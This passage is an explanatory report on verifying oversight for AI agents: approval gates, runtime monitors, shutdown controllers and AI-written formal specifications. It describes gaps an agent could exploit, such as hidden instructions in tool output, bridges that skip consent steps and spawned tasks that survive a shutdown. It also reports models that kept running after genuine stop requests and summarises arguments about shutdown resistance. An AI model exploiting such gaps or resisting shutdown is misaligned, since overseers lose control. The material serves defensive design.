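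IronFleet's specification did not require the system to recognise repeated requests. The code did recognise them, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the altered code still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, because they understood linearizability, the property they had proved, as not including this requirement. Users who understood the term differently would have relied on a guarantee that nobody had proved. A team that buys a "verified" gate should therefore ask to read the property that was proved, for instance to see whether it limits each approval to a single use.

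The faulty build tool was more alarming because it accepted any program when the prover crashed, including one that asserted something false. It stopped reading the verifier's output before it reached the crash message. An incompatible set of libraries in IronFleet's own distribution caused such a crash. Regularly checking a statement that should fail, as in the worked example, would catch this problem with little effort.

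The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is strong evidence in favour of verification. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in a single year in the issue trackers of four widely used unverified distributed systems. They warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, since the verified systems were small prototypes and the others were large products with many users. But they have a good explanation for the difference in protocol bugs, which is that a verified component can lack a proved property only if it contains a bug and the specification or the verifier has a matching fault that hides it.

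Most of the failed assumptions were in a few hundred lines of code and specification at the edges of the verified part, not in the operating system or the core of the prover. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its shim layer. Tests aimed at these edges detected 13 of the 16 bugs, so a team that has verified its gate's decision function can catch many of the remaining bugs by testing the code that reads approvals, stores revocations and restarts the gate.

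### The Wi-Fi handshake

Two components can each have a correct proof and still fail together. When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to confirm that both know the network's password and to agree on a fresh encryption key. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) recounts that researchers had proved that the key stays secret and that the encryption is secure, and that for over a decade the only known attack was guessing passwords. Vanhoef then found a weakness, known as KRACK, that let attackers within range read traffic that should have been unreadable. The fault was in the Wi-Fi standard, so even devices that followed it correctly were likely to be vulnerable.

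KRACK did not contradict either proof. The encryption is secure only if a counter never repeats a value under the same key. The handshake proof established that outsiders cannot learn the key, but its model left out when and how often a device starts using the key. An attacker could make a device start using the same key again, which reset the counter.

The researchers had proved separately that the handshake and the encryption each met their requirements, given certain assumptions about their environments. The encryption proof assumed that the counter never repeats. The handshake had to guarantee this, but its proof covered only secrecy and identity, so nobody had proved that the encryption's assumption held when the two were used together.

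Oversight protocols can have the same kind of gap. Suppose one team proves that the approval service issues an approval only when an entitled person grants it, and another proves that the deployment service never acts without a valid approval. If each team assumes the other ensures that an approval is used only once, one approval can authorise two deployments.

Repairing the Wi-Fi standard took more than one attempt. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) found that attackers could still reinstall some keys by combining different kinds of message, and concluded that prevention was harder than they had expected. They called for a formal model of the standard, and researchers later built one that included the reuse of counters. The model showed the attacks on the unrepaired standard, and the researchers proved the keys secure once they added the repairs. This took about a year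 of one person's work. Formal methods could therefore have found KRACK, but only if someone had thought to model key installation.

### Protocols between agents

Agents increasingly use shared protocols to reach tools and one another, so a gate's environment may include several such protocols. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) used TLA+ to examine five of them. The best known are MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which lets agents delegate tasks to other agents.

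Their models distinguish three kinds of step. Protocol steps are the ones the published rules describe. Environment steps are events without malice, such as an expired credential or a failed connection. Adversary steps are attacks, such as hiding instructions in a tool's output. A counterexample therefore shows whether the protocol can fail by itself or only under attack. Teams modelling a gate could use the same division, since a revocation delayed by a slow network needs a different remedy from one delayed by an attacker.

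Zheng and Zhang checked the protocols against 11 security principles and found 33 violations. One principle is that agents must not pass on more authority than they have:

delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A],

where the left side is what agent A has delegated to agent B and the right side is what A could originally do. Another is that closing a session must revoke its credentials. Zheng and Zhang write this as an invariant, so a protocol that closes the session and revokes the credentials a moment later violates it.

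Many of the 33 violations concern rules that the protocols never adopted. Zheng and Zhang sort their properties into those a protocol requires, those it recommends, those they added because the protocol doesn't cover them, and those that belong to a part of the protocol nobody has fully written. Only two of the nine examples they list are requirements. For instance, MCP requires servers to clean up tool outputs, and its reference software breached that rule. A2A has no rule limiting what agents may delegate, so its violation of the delegation principle is a gap in the design. Zheng and Zhang do not say how all 33 divide among the four groups, and they checked one protocol against only seven of the principles.

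They also turned counterexamples into tests and ran 42 of them against reference software and official servers. They report that the tests confirmed violations in real implementations but have withheld the details while developers prepare fixes, so readers cannot tell how many of the 42 tests exposed a fault.

#### Combining protocols

Companies often connect two protocols through a bridge, a program that passes results from one to the other. In five models of such combinations, 20 of 21 invariants failed. In one pattern, an agent can avoid asking for a person's consent, which one protocol requires, by routing the operation through another protocol that has no consent step. In another, a hidden instruction in a tool's output passes through the bridge and leads an agent on the other side to delegate more authority than it should.

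Zheng and Zhang stress that nobody could have found the 20 violations by analysing each protocol alone. This is partly true by definition, because the invariants describe the bridge between protocols and only the combined models contain one. The models also give the bridge no safeguards, since no protocol requires any. The result therefore shows that the protocols do not ensure a safe bridge, but it does not show that every company's bridge is unsafe. A team with a verified gate on one protocol has good reason to check whether any bridge bypasses it.

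The models are small, with two or three agents and two capabilities. The violations remain valid, but larger systems might violate the one combined invariant that held and any principle that a single protocol satisfied.

### What a shutdown has to reach

The shutdown in the worked example ended one process, given a fairness assumption about whoever performs the halt. An agent that has been working for an hour may have set much more in motion. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a coordinated shutdown for environments where researchers test agents, but deployed agents can leave the same things behind. The shutdown controller has to find and reach:

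- programs that the agent started and tasks still waiting to run, since both can outlive the agent's own process;
- schedules that would start new work later;
- other agents to which it delegated work, along with anything they started;
- credentials and permissions that the remaining work could use;
- saved instructions, shared memory and changed settings that could restart the work;
- tasks set to begin when the agent stops sending a regular signal.

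Before the controller stops the agent, it must disable any task that starts when the agent goes silent. If the agent supports a service that people need, a trusted replacement must also take over first. A model checker can search for shutdown sequences that go wrong, but only if the specification includes the tasks, schedules and signals, not just a single variable called halted.

Let W be the set of all work that the agent has started, directly or through others, and K the set of work in the controller's records. Stopping everything in K stops everything only if

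W ⊆ K.

Lu therefore wants the surrounding software to record work as agents start or delegate it, and to keep these records where agents cannot change them. This applies complete mediation to starting work also. When records are incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated tasks to be sure of stopping the right ones.

W can also grow during the shutdown. Suppose that whenever the controller cancels a task, another task starts a new one. The liveness property "every task that starts eventually halts" then holds, but some task is always running. The team needs the stronger property ◇□(no task is running), which means that from some point on, nothing runs. The controller can achieve this by removing the ability to start new tasks before it cancels the existing ones.

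After the shutdown, a separate program should check that no processes are running, no tasks are waiting and no access remains. Lu points out that this is much easier than understanding what the agent was trying to do. But the check covers only the places the program inspects, so both the controller and the check would miss a task on a forgotten machine. An urgent stop should not wait for this check.

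Some of an agent's actions have effects that no controller can reverse. If the agent has sent a customer's data to another company, ending its processes does not bring the data back. A stop command can prevent further transfers, but only a gate that acts before a transfer could have prevented that one. Teams should therefore list the actions whose effects nobody can undo and give them the strictest approval rules.

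### Monitoring the model while the system runs

Engineers who work on cars, aircraft and robots have a well-developed way to check assumptions during operation. Their proofs depend on simplified models of physics, and *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a safety proof applies to the real machine only as far as the model is adequate. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive monitors for these checks from a verified model and proves that the monitors are correct.

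One example is a water tank with a maximum level m. A controller chooses the flow f, which is positive for filling and negative for draining, and runs again after at most ε seconds. The model permits only flows between −1 litre per second and (m − x)/ε, where x is the current level, so the tank cannot overflow before the controller runs again.

ModelPlex uses three monitors.

The controller monitor checks each decision before the valves move. It rejects any flow outside the permitted range and substitutes a safe action. The controller can therefore be complicated and unverified, just as the agent behind a gate can be.

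The **model monitor** compares each reading with the one before. If a plus sign marks the new values and t⁺ is the time since the last decision, it requires

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

The monitor uses the equation for x⁺ to check the model's physics against the real system. If the level rises faster than the chosen flow would cause, the model no longer fits it. In practice, the monitor needs some tolerance for imprecise measurements.

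The **prediction monitor** handles mismatches that the model monitor would detect too late. Suppose a 10-litre tank contains 8 litres and the controller runs every two seconds. A flow of 1 litre per second is permitted and should fill the tank exactly. If an undetected leak into the tank adds 0.05 litres per second, the total will reach 10.1 litres, and the tank will overflow before the model monitor detects the leak. The prediction monitor assumes a limit on such disturbances. If the limit is 0.05 litres per second, the flow f must satisfy 8 + 2(f + 0.05) ≤ 10, so the monitor allows at most 0.95 litres per second.

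#### The theorem behind the monitors

Mitsch and Platzer start from a proof of φ → [α*]ψ, where α is one round of the model, such as a decision and the flow that follows, and α* is any number of rounds. The formula means that every run of the model that starts in a state satisfying φ ends in a state satisfying ψ, such as one where the water level is between 0 and m.

Let ν₀, ν₁, …, νₙ be the readings from the real system. By the theorem, if ν₀ satisfies φ and every consecutive pair νᵢ, νᵢ₊₁ passes the model monitor, then νₙ satisfies ψ. A pair passes only if the model could have gone from the first reading to the second. Joining the pairs therefore gives a run of the model from ν₀ to νₙ, and the earlier proof covers all such runs. By a similar theorem, any decision the controller monitor accepts preserves the invariant used in the proof.

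Maric's step-by-step check of smart contracts lacked this guarantee because it accepted each step's starting state without checking it. The ModelPlex theorem applies only if the first state is acceptable and each pair of states begins with the state that ended the previous pair. If something changes the state between two checked steps, the theorem's conclusion no longer follows.

#### What the monitors cannot see

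The theorem covers only the moments when readings are taken. To extend it to the time between readings, Mitsch and Platzer have to assume a limit on how far reality departs from the model. Without that limit, the tank could overflow and drain again between two normal readings. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that sensors reveal only in part, but the extended method still requires a model of what the sensors miss. The proof also covers only the monitor's formula, and Mitsch and Platzer did not verify the translation of that formula into running code.

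Occasional readings are even less informative for an approval gate. As in the worked example, the final values are the same whether a deployment happens just before a revocation or just after it, so a monitor that compares only the readings cannot detect which came first. It needs a record of all events in the order they occurred.

A deployment that bypasses the gate is even harder to detect, because it changes none of the gate's variables and leaves no trace in its records. To detect it, the monitor has to compare the deployments that the live service recorded with those that the gate allowed. Each of the gate's assumptions needs a similar comparison with something outside the gate, and each comparison has its own blind spot.

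| Assumption | What a monitor can compare | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | deployments on the live service with those the gate allowed | a deployment that the service did not record |
| Protected credentials | each use of a credential with the gate's requests | a stolen copy that nobody has used yet |
| Honest approval records | each approval's signature with the list of approvers | another person using an approver's account |
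| Correct configuration | current settings with those the team checked | a setting that was already wrong at the check |
| Working clocks | the gate's clock with several others | an error that all the clocks share |

A monitor also needs something to act on its findings. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes building monitors from run-time assurance, which includes blocking an action or switching to a verified controller. For the water tank, the safe action is to drain it. A gate's usual safe action is to refuse requests, but by the time the monitor detects an unexplained deployment, the new version is already live. Refusing all requests would also block the rollback, so the team has to decide in advance which corrective actions remain available and who may approve them.

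## How much can be proved when the agent and the approver are unspecified?

The agent and the approver are also part of the gate's environment, but nobody has a specification of either. The worked example therefore lets both act at any time. Its safety result covers every confined agent and every approver, so it guarantees only properties that hold even for the worst of them.

The specification allows a run in which an agent asks to deploy a faulty release and the approver agrees. The proof therefore establishes that someone gave permission, but not that giving it was wise.

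### Approved steps with an unwanted result

Harm can also build up from requests that each look reasonable. Suppose a company keeps seven daily backups of a database and asks an agent to cut storage costs. The agent asks to delete Monday's backup, and the approver agrees, since the company can spare one of seven. An hour later the agent asks to delete Tuesday's, and so on through Sunday's. Each request covers one file, and no approver sees how many are left. After seven approvals, the company has no backups, which nobody wanted. The gate still worked as proved, because every deletion had a live approval for exactly that action.

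The invariant □(backups ≥ 1) would prevent this. It is an ordinary safety property, but it needs a variable that counts the backups, and someone has to think of adding it. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes "Policies on Paths", a framework that allows such rules by making a policy depend on the agent's whole sequence of actions. Teams cannot find the dangerous sequences by listing every possible one, since even 20 kinds of action give 8,000 (20³) sequences of three. They have to state the result they want to avoid, which is easy for "no backups left" and much harder for "our customers are worse off".

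At the other extreme, a gate that refuses every request satisfies its safety rules but is useless. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, acknowledge that a very conservative safety layer "could certifiably block all actions". Zhang and colleagues' gate came close to blocking everything. To prove that a gate leads to useful work, a team would have to know something about what the agent will request.

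### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Engineers can prove more if they assume something about the part they cannot specify. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they divide the system into a part M₁ that they can analyse and a part M₂ that they cannot. They prove that the system has a property P if it satisfies a condition A, and then look for evidence that M₂ ensures A. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the rule: from

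⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩

it follows that

⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩.

The triple ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. "True" is a condition that every system satisfies, and M₁ ‖ M₂ means M₁ and M₂ running together.

For an oversight protocol, M₁ is the gate and M₂ is the agent. If P is "no deployment without a live grant" and the agent is confined, A can be "true", which is why the worked example needed no evidence about the agent's choices. If P is "no harmful deployment" and the approver might agree to anything, A has to be "the agent never requests a harmful deployment", which only restates the problem. The rule is most useful when A is easier to test than P.

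### Steering an aircraft by camera

Păsăreanu and colleagues found such a condition for an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A camera photographs the taxiway, and TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network, estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. A conventional controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

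Here M₁ is the controller and a simplified model of how the plane moves, and M₂ is the camera and the network. In the smallest version, the researchers divided distance and angle into three ranges each, so the network had nine possible outputs. They first checked that the plane stays safe if every estimate is correct. Then they let the estimates take any value and worked backwards from the unsafe states to find the sequences of estimates that could lead to them. The weakest assumption excludes those sequences and no others. The model of M₁ had 99 states, but the assumption had only 7, and computing it took less than a tenth of a second.

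This condition is easier to meet than perfect accuracy. For instance, if the plane is far to the right and pointing right, the network's estimate can safely be that it is in the middle and pointing right, because the controller turns left in both cases. Developers can test the network only for mistakes that violate the condition.

Păsăreanu and colleagues considered it infeasible to prove the second half of the rule, that the network satisfies the assumption, because the network is so complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely. They proposed using the assumption as a run-time monitor that aborts when the network's estimates violate it. With this monitor, the model satisfied both safety properties whatever the network did, but the plane's chance of completing its journey still depended on the network's accuracy. The probability of an abort approached 1 as the journey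 got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. If the chance of an abort were 1% at each step, for example, 63% of journeys would be aborted within 100 steps.

In a related study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues calculated how often the network's mistakes would cause a violation. They replaced the camera and the network with probabilities measured on 11,108 images. For example, when the plane was pointing straight ahead, the network recognised this in 4,748 of 7,035 images, or 67.5%. A probabilistic model checker then computed the chance that the plane would leave the taxiway within a given number of steps. The chance fell when the system used only images that passed a check on the network's internal values, as about 82% did. If an image failed, the system took another, and it aborted after several failures in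 a row.

These probabilities apply only if the images in operation resemble the test images and conditions do not change. The model also treats each failed check as independent of the last, although fog could spoil many images in succession. The researchers computed confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but they could not extend the calculation beyond four steps within two hours.

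### Finding a condition for language models

It was possible to derive an assumption for TaxiNet's task because the network had few relevant outputs and the safety properties were stated in metres and degrees. A language model can request a huge variety of actions, and nobody has a formula defining a harmful request from which to derive an assumption.

Bensalem and colleagues instead propose a probabilistic guarantee for a design with three layers, which check the agent's plan, its surroundings and its physical movements. If the layers succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three succeed with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. Three layers that each succeed with probability 95% would therefore all succeed with probability at least 85%, even if their failures were related.

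Nobody can yet supply reliable values for these probabilities, and Bensalem and colleagues explain why. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps, so a long log does not provide independent samples. The same instruction can produce different plans. When a developer updates the model, the team has to measure everything again. If several layers use the same model, one weakness can defeat them all.

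The closest thing to a usable condition comes from Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. A contract contains hard rules, which the agent must never break, and soft rules, which it may break briefly. An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" the contract if two things hold:

- with probability at least p, it breaks no hard rule during a session;
- with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it follows drops below 1 − δ, the share recovers within k steps.

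Developers can test on real runs whether an agent meets its contract, but they have to choose the contract's rules themselves. TaxiNet's assumption came from the safety property, so meeting it was enough to keep the modelled plane safe. An agent, by contrast, can meet its contract and still do harm that the rules don't mention.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested 18,000 runs in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90% of the runs where at least one failed. A second copy is therefore a poor check on the first, and a team that assumes the two fail independently will overestimate its protection.

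A team that doesn't assume its agents fail independently can often guarantee very little. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, at least one could fail in every run, so the group's guaranteed success rate is zero. Measuring how often the agents succeed together improves the guarantee. In one four-stage system, Bhardwaj and colleagues raised it from 25% to 41% by using more of these measurements. This is evidence about a learned component, but it covers only one set of tasks, and few operators would give an agent write access to a live database with a guaranteed success rate of 41%.

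### What approvers let through

If nobody can show that an agent's requests are harmless, preventing harm depends on the approver. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, found that only 47.7% believed they read such requests carefully. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because if 1% of requests are harmful, a perfect approver will still accept 99%.

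A better test is to show people a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto Mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

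Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making Auto Mode the default. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But even if people catch three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they still miss most of them.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and a gate has been proved to execute nothing without approval. If the approver rejects a share c of the harmful requests, the gate will still execute the other 100(1 − c).

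| Approver | Harmful requests caught | Effects without approval | Harmful effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0 | 95 |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | 0 | 86 |
| Auto Mode | 89% | 0 | 11 |

The proof guarantees the column of zeros. The last column depends entirely on the approver.

Splitting a task into more approvals helps only if the individual steps look suspicious. If an approver refuses each of the seven backup deletions with the ordinary probability of 3%, independently of the others, all seven are approved 81% of the time. The extra prompts may also make the approver less attentive.

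People outside the software industry have similar difficulties. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 such people to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who decided on each action individually approved 40% of the excessive ones. Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved 67% of the excessive actions they were then asked about. The software blocked all 31 excessive actions covered by a "never" rule.

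Nothing in Yan's simulation affected real accounts, and some of the excessive actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. About 90% of the participants who saw that request approved it. But more than a third of the participants who decided on each action separately let the agent read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

Approval prompts often give people too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had set the software to approve actions automatically. In 31 cases, the prompt gave too little information, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a command to run a setup script is also approving whatever the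 script contains.

Teams should therefore make the gate refuse anything they never want the agent to do. A rule that blocks all writes to the live database during a freeze works equally well whether the approver is careful, tired or absent. For other actions, asking people to approve a plan may work better than asking about each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may reflect taste rather than danger, but a plan shows the steps together, so a reader could notice that it deletes all seven backups.

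According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often. For users who work this way, control depends on the agent stopping when they tell it to.

### Would an agent want to keep its off switch?

A protocol determines what should happen after a stop command. Whether an agent has a reason to avoid that command is a separate question, about its aims. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this question with a simple model. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot is designed to maximise that value but does not know it exactly. It has three options:

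- act at once and bypass the person, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off.

A perfectly rational person allows the action only if U is at least 0, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of either other option. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6, because the person blocks the action when U is −10. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone. If the robot is certain about U, waiting has no advantage, and any chance that the person will make a mistake gives the robot a reason to bypass them.

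Human mistakes also matter when the robot is uncertain. If the person catches only 13.6% of bad actions, like Anthropic's testers, waiting is worth 6 − 0.864 × 4, or about 2.54. If the person also wrongly stops one good action in ten, waiting is worth about 1.94, less than acting at once. Careless approval lets harmful actions through and, in this model, also weakens the agent's reason to accept oversight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

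The theorem applies to a robot that aims to benefit the person and reasons correctly about what the person knows. Engineers cannot use it in a proof about a trained model because they have no specification of the model's aims.

Other researchers have argued that capable agents will tend to resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines whether these arguments show that it is hard to design competent agents that would accept shutdown when they would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. One argument is that staying active helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, so this does not show that it will resist. Another argument is the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what happens if it stays on will prevent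 its own shutdown. Thorstad answers that a request to shut down is itself evidence that continuing would be bad, much as in the off-switch game. He also considers the experimental evidence too narrow to support predictions about catastrophes.

Thorstad adds that some proposed remedies make agents less useful. One is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In a simple game where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins, such an agent chooses at random whether to press it, however many coins the longer run offers.

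These objections weaken the case that shutdown will be difficult without showing that it will be easy. They also concern catastrophes, while most operators need to stop agents for ordinary reasons, such as a faulty release. Operators don't have to settle the dispute about incentives if the halt works without the agent's cooperation.

### Who should perform the halt

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports 63,000 tests of seven models. The models usually complied with stop requests, but none did so in every scenario, and some continued even after verifying that a request was genuine. Relying on the model also creates the risk that it will stop for a fake request. When the models could not check where a request came from, those that complied most with genuine requests also tended to be the easiest to stop with a fake one.

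A supervisor outside the agent's control should therefore perform the halt. It can check the operator's signature with ordinary code, and the liveness proof then needs a fairness assumption only about the supervisor, as in the worked example. The supervisor can first signal the agent to stop and allow it a few seconds to finish a write, then end the process whether or not the agent has complied.

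## Can AI keep specifications and code in step?

In September 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic described in a post using Claude Opus 5.5 to write TLA+ and Lean models of parts of the Claude Agent SDK, the company's software for building agents. According to Wayne, Opus used TLA+ to find race conditions in code. Mészáros and colleagues also discuss the post. Neither they nor Wayne identify the parts modeled or the bugs found, or say whether anyone confirmed the bugs. They also don't mention permission handling, so the episode is not evidence that the SDK's approval checks work.

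Specifications drift from code largely because keeping them together takes skilled work. MongoDB's failed attempt at trace validation, for example, took two engineers ten weeks. AI may reduce that work. Brooker (2026) estimates in *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* that a new library for distributed locks took three hours of his own time and a day of work by an AI coding tool. He has not read a line of the implementation, and his view that it probably has the lowest density of bugs of any code he has written in 30 years is an expectation rather than a measurement.

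### Raft in theory and in production

Raft is a published protocol that servers use to agree on a shared log. It has a TLA+ specification, and researchers have proved it correct. But in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, TW Lim, a technical writer at Antithesis, which sells software testing, reported that the company found bugs in every Raft implementation it tested.

Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), which Wayne co-wrote, explains that many implementations depart from the proof's assumptions, redesign the protocol for speed or add features the proof doesn't cover. Engineers' specifications often miss these changes. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes a similar gap in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other servers. The code splits what the protocol treats as one atomic action into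 several concurrent operations, so a specification of the protocol alone cannot reveal errors in how those operations interleave.

Antithesis therefore wanted specifications of the code, and chose two production libraries, one from etcd and one from HashiCorp. The etcd library already had a TLA+ specification meant for trace validation, but it had fallen out of date. Claude Fable 5.2 inferred new specifications from the code of both libraries. The engineers then alternated between model checking, trace validation on test runs of the real libraries, and attempts at proof. Each method exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the specification. The engineers patched the bugs and refined the specifications until they had proofs and every test run conformed to them.

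Requiring both results puts pressure on the specification from two sides. Let Runs be the recorded test runs, Spec the behaviours the specification allows, and Safe the behaviours with the required safety properties. Antithesis established

Runs ⊆ Spec ⊆ Safe.

A specification of textbook Raft would be safe but could reject real runs. Nobody could prove safety for a specification that allowed everything, even though it would accept every run. Users want proof that everything the library can do is safe (Code ⊆ Safe), but behaviours that no test run exercised remain unchecked.

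The proofs show, for instance, that a cluster never has two leaders in the same term, the period that begins with an election. They apply to the designs with Antithesis's fixes and workarounds in place, and only to the features it modelled. The etcd specification covers changes to the set of servers, but the HashiCorp one does not. Antithesis names only safety properties, so a similar result for a gate would not show that a stop leads to a halt.

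People still told the AI which features to include and which scenarios to model-check, made one refinement by hand, and reviewed the safety properties. The engineers who did this were specialists in testing and formal methods, and many teams building an approval gate have no such specialists.

Proofs about the code itself do not yet replace this work. Antithesis points out that Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code both model only single-threaded code. Such proofs would therefore not cover a revocation that arrives between two of the agent's steps.

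### How well AI writes specifications

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, test whether AI can write TLA+ specifications of real code. The benchmark covers eleven systems, from a simple lock to implementations of Raft, and scores each specification on four measures:

- **syntax**, whether it is valid TLA+;
- **runtime**, the share of its actions that TLC can execute without errors;
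- **conformance**, the share of the code's logged actions that trace validation covers without a mismatch;
- **invariants**, whether it satisfies properties that people supplied.

In May 2026 SIGOPS, an association of operating-systems researchers, published results for newer models. Most scored close to 100% on syntax, but the latest leading models averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. They tended to write the textbook protocol instead of describing the code. In ZooKeeper, for example, a server keeps only the latest vote from each other server, but Claude Sonnet's specification also kept the old votes. In a specification of a gate, the same mistake would keep a person's old approval after a new decision had replaced it.

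Those results are for models without a specialised agent around them. Cheng, Su and colleagues built such an agent in *Specula* (2026). It reads a system's code and history, writes a specification, runs trace validation and model checking, and repairs its own mistakes. When it finds a violation, it tries to reproduce the fault in the real code. The same SIGOPS article reports that Specula achieved full conformance and invariant scores on SysMoBench's tasks. The table gives its results on five further systems.

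| Agent | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specula with Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 79% | 70% | 84% | 2 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and TLA+ tools | 82% | 75% | 82% | 3 |
| Specula with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 10 |
| Specula with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 51% | 17% | 0 |

Specula's perfect score is limited evidence of its ability because it revises its specifications using the same kinds of check that the benchmark uses for scoring. The bugs it found are stronger evidence. Specula found 249 bugs across 48 systems, and 207 of them were new. The team reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68 by the time of the paper. One was a deadlock that had been in a widely used library for at least five years.

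Checking a system took a median of 3.7 hours and cost $57. Microsoft's CCF project merges about 16 changes a week, so a complete rerun after every change would cost about $900 a week, far less than an engineer's salary. A small gate should cost less to check than a database. For many teams, money is no longer a good reason to let a specification go out of date.

### How well AI proves them

*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI a specification and a property, and the AI must either prove the property with TLAPS, the TLA+ proof system, or find a counterexample. The score does not measure whether the specification matches any code.

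The hard part is usually finding an inductive invariant. To prove that P always holds, one looks for a condition I such that

Init ⇒ I, I ∧ [Next]ᵥ ⇒ I′ and I ⇒ P.

In words, I holds at the start, every step preserves it, and it implies P. Take the first version of the approval gate, with separate Check and Commit steps, and let P be "if progress is done, grant is not none". P is true in all 14 reachable states, but it cannot serve as I because it allows a state in which progress is checked and grant is none, and a Commit from that state would violate P. That state is unreachable, so TLC never visits it, but a proof has to exclude it. The stronger condition "if progress is not idle, grant is not none" does so, and every step preserves it.

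For real systems, these conditions can be very long. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines of intermediate proofs about ZooKeeper's leadership rules but failed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded by treating both recorded votes and messages in transit as claims of support for a leader.

The full benchmark has 265 properties, and the team tested models on 70 that remain difficult. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, proving 31 (44.3%) in at least one of three attempts, while Astra proved 42.9%. Sol proved all 15 properties of one hardware protocol, including liveness. For the etcd library, it proved that each term has at most one leader, but not that committed entries survive. The evaluation included only OpenAI's models. Easier problems are no longer much of a test. Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a blog post by one of the benchmark's developers, reports that current agents already complete proofs for classics such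 as Byzantine Paxos, which tolerates malicious servers.

On 20 November the benchmark's leaderboard still listed Specula's specifications of the etcd and HashiCorp libraries as unsolved, according to Antithesis. Antithesis had proved the main safety properties of the same libraries using its own specifications, which it had refined until they were provable. How easily an AI can prove something about a program therefore depends a lot on the program's specification.

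While preparing the tasks, the TLAPS-Bench team found 46 faults in the specifications, many of which engineers had already model-checked heavily. In a MongoDB specification, a transaction could use two routers with different read times. TLC had missed the error because its configuration contained only one router. Checking an approval gate with only one approver could miss a similar fault.

Translating a specification into another language can create new gaps. Mészáros and colleagues built a system that produced more than 3,000 proofs by translating TLA+ into Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Metadata's *TLA-Verus* (2026) objects that nothing shows the translated specifications mean the same as the originals, and that nothing connects the translations to running code.

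### Properties that are too weak

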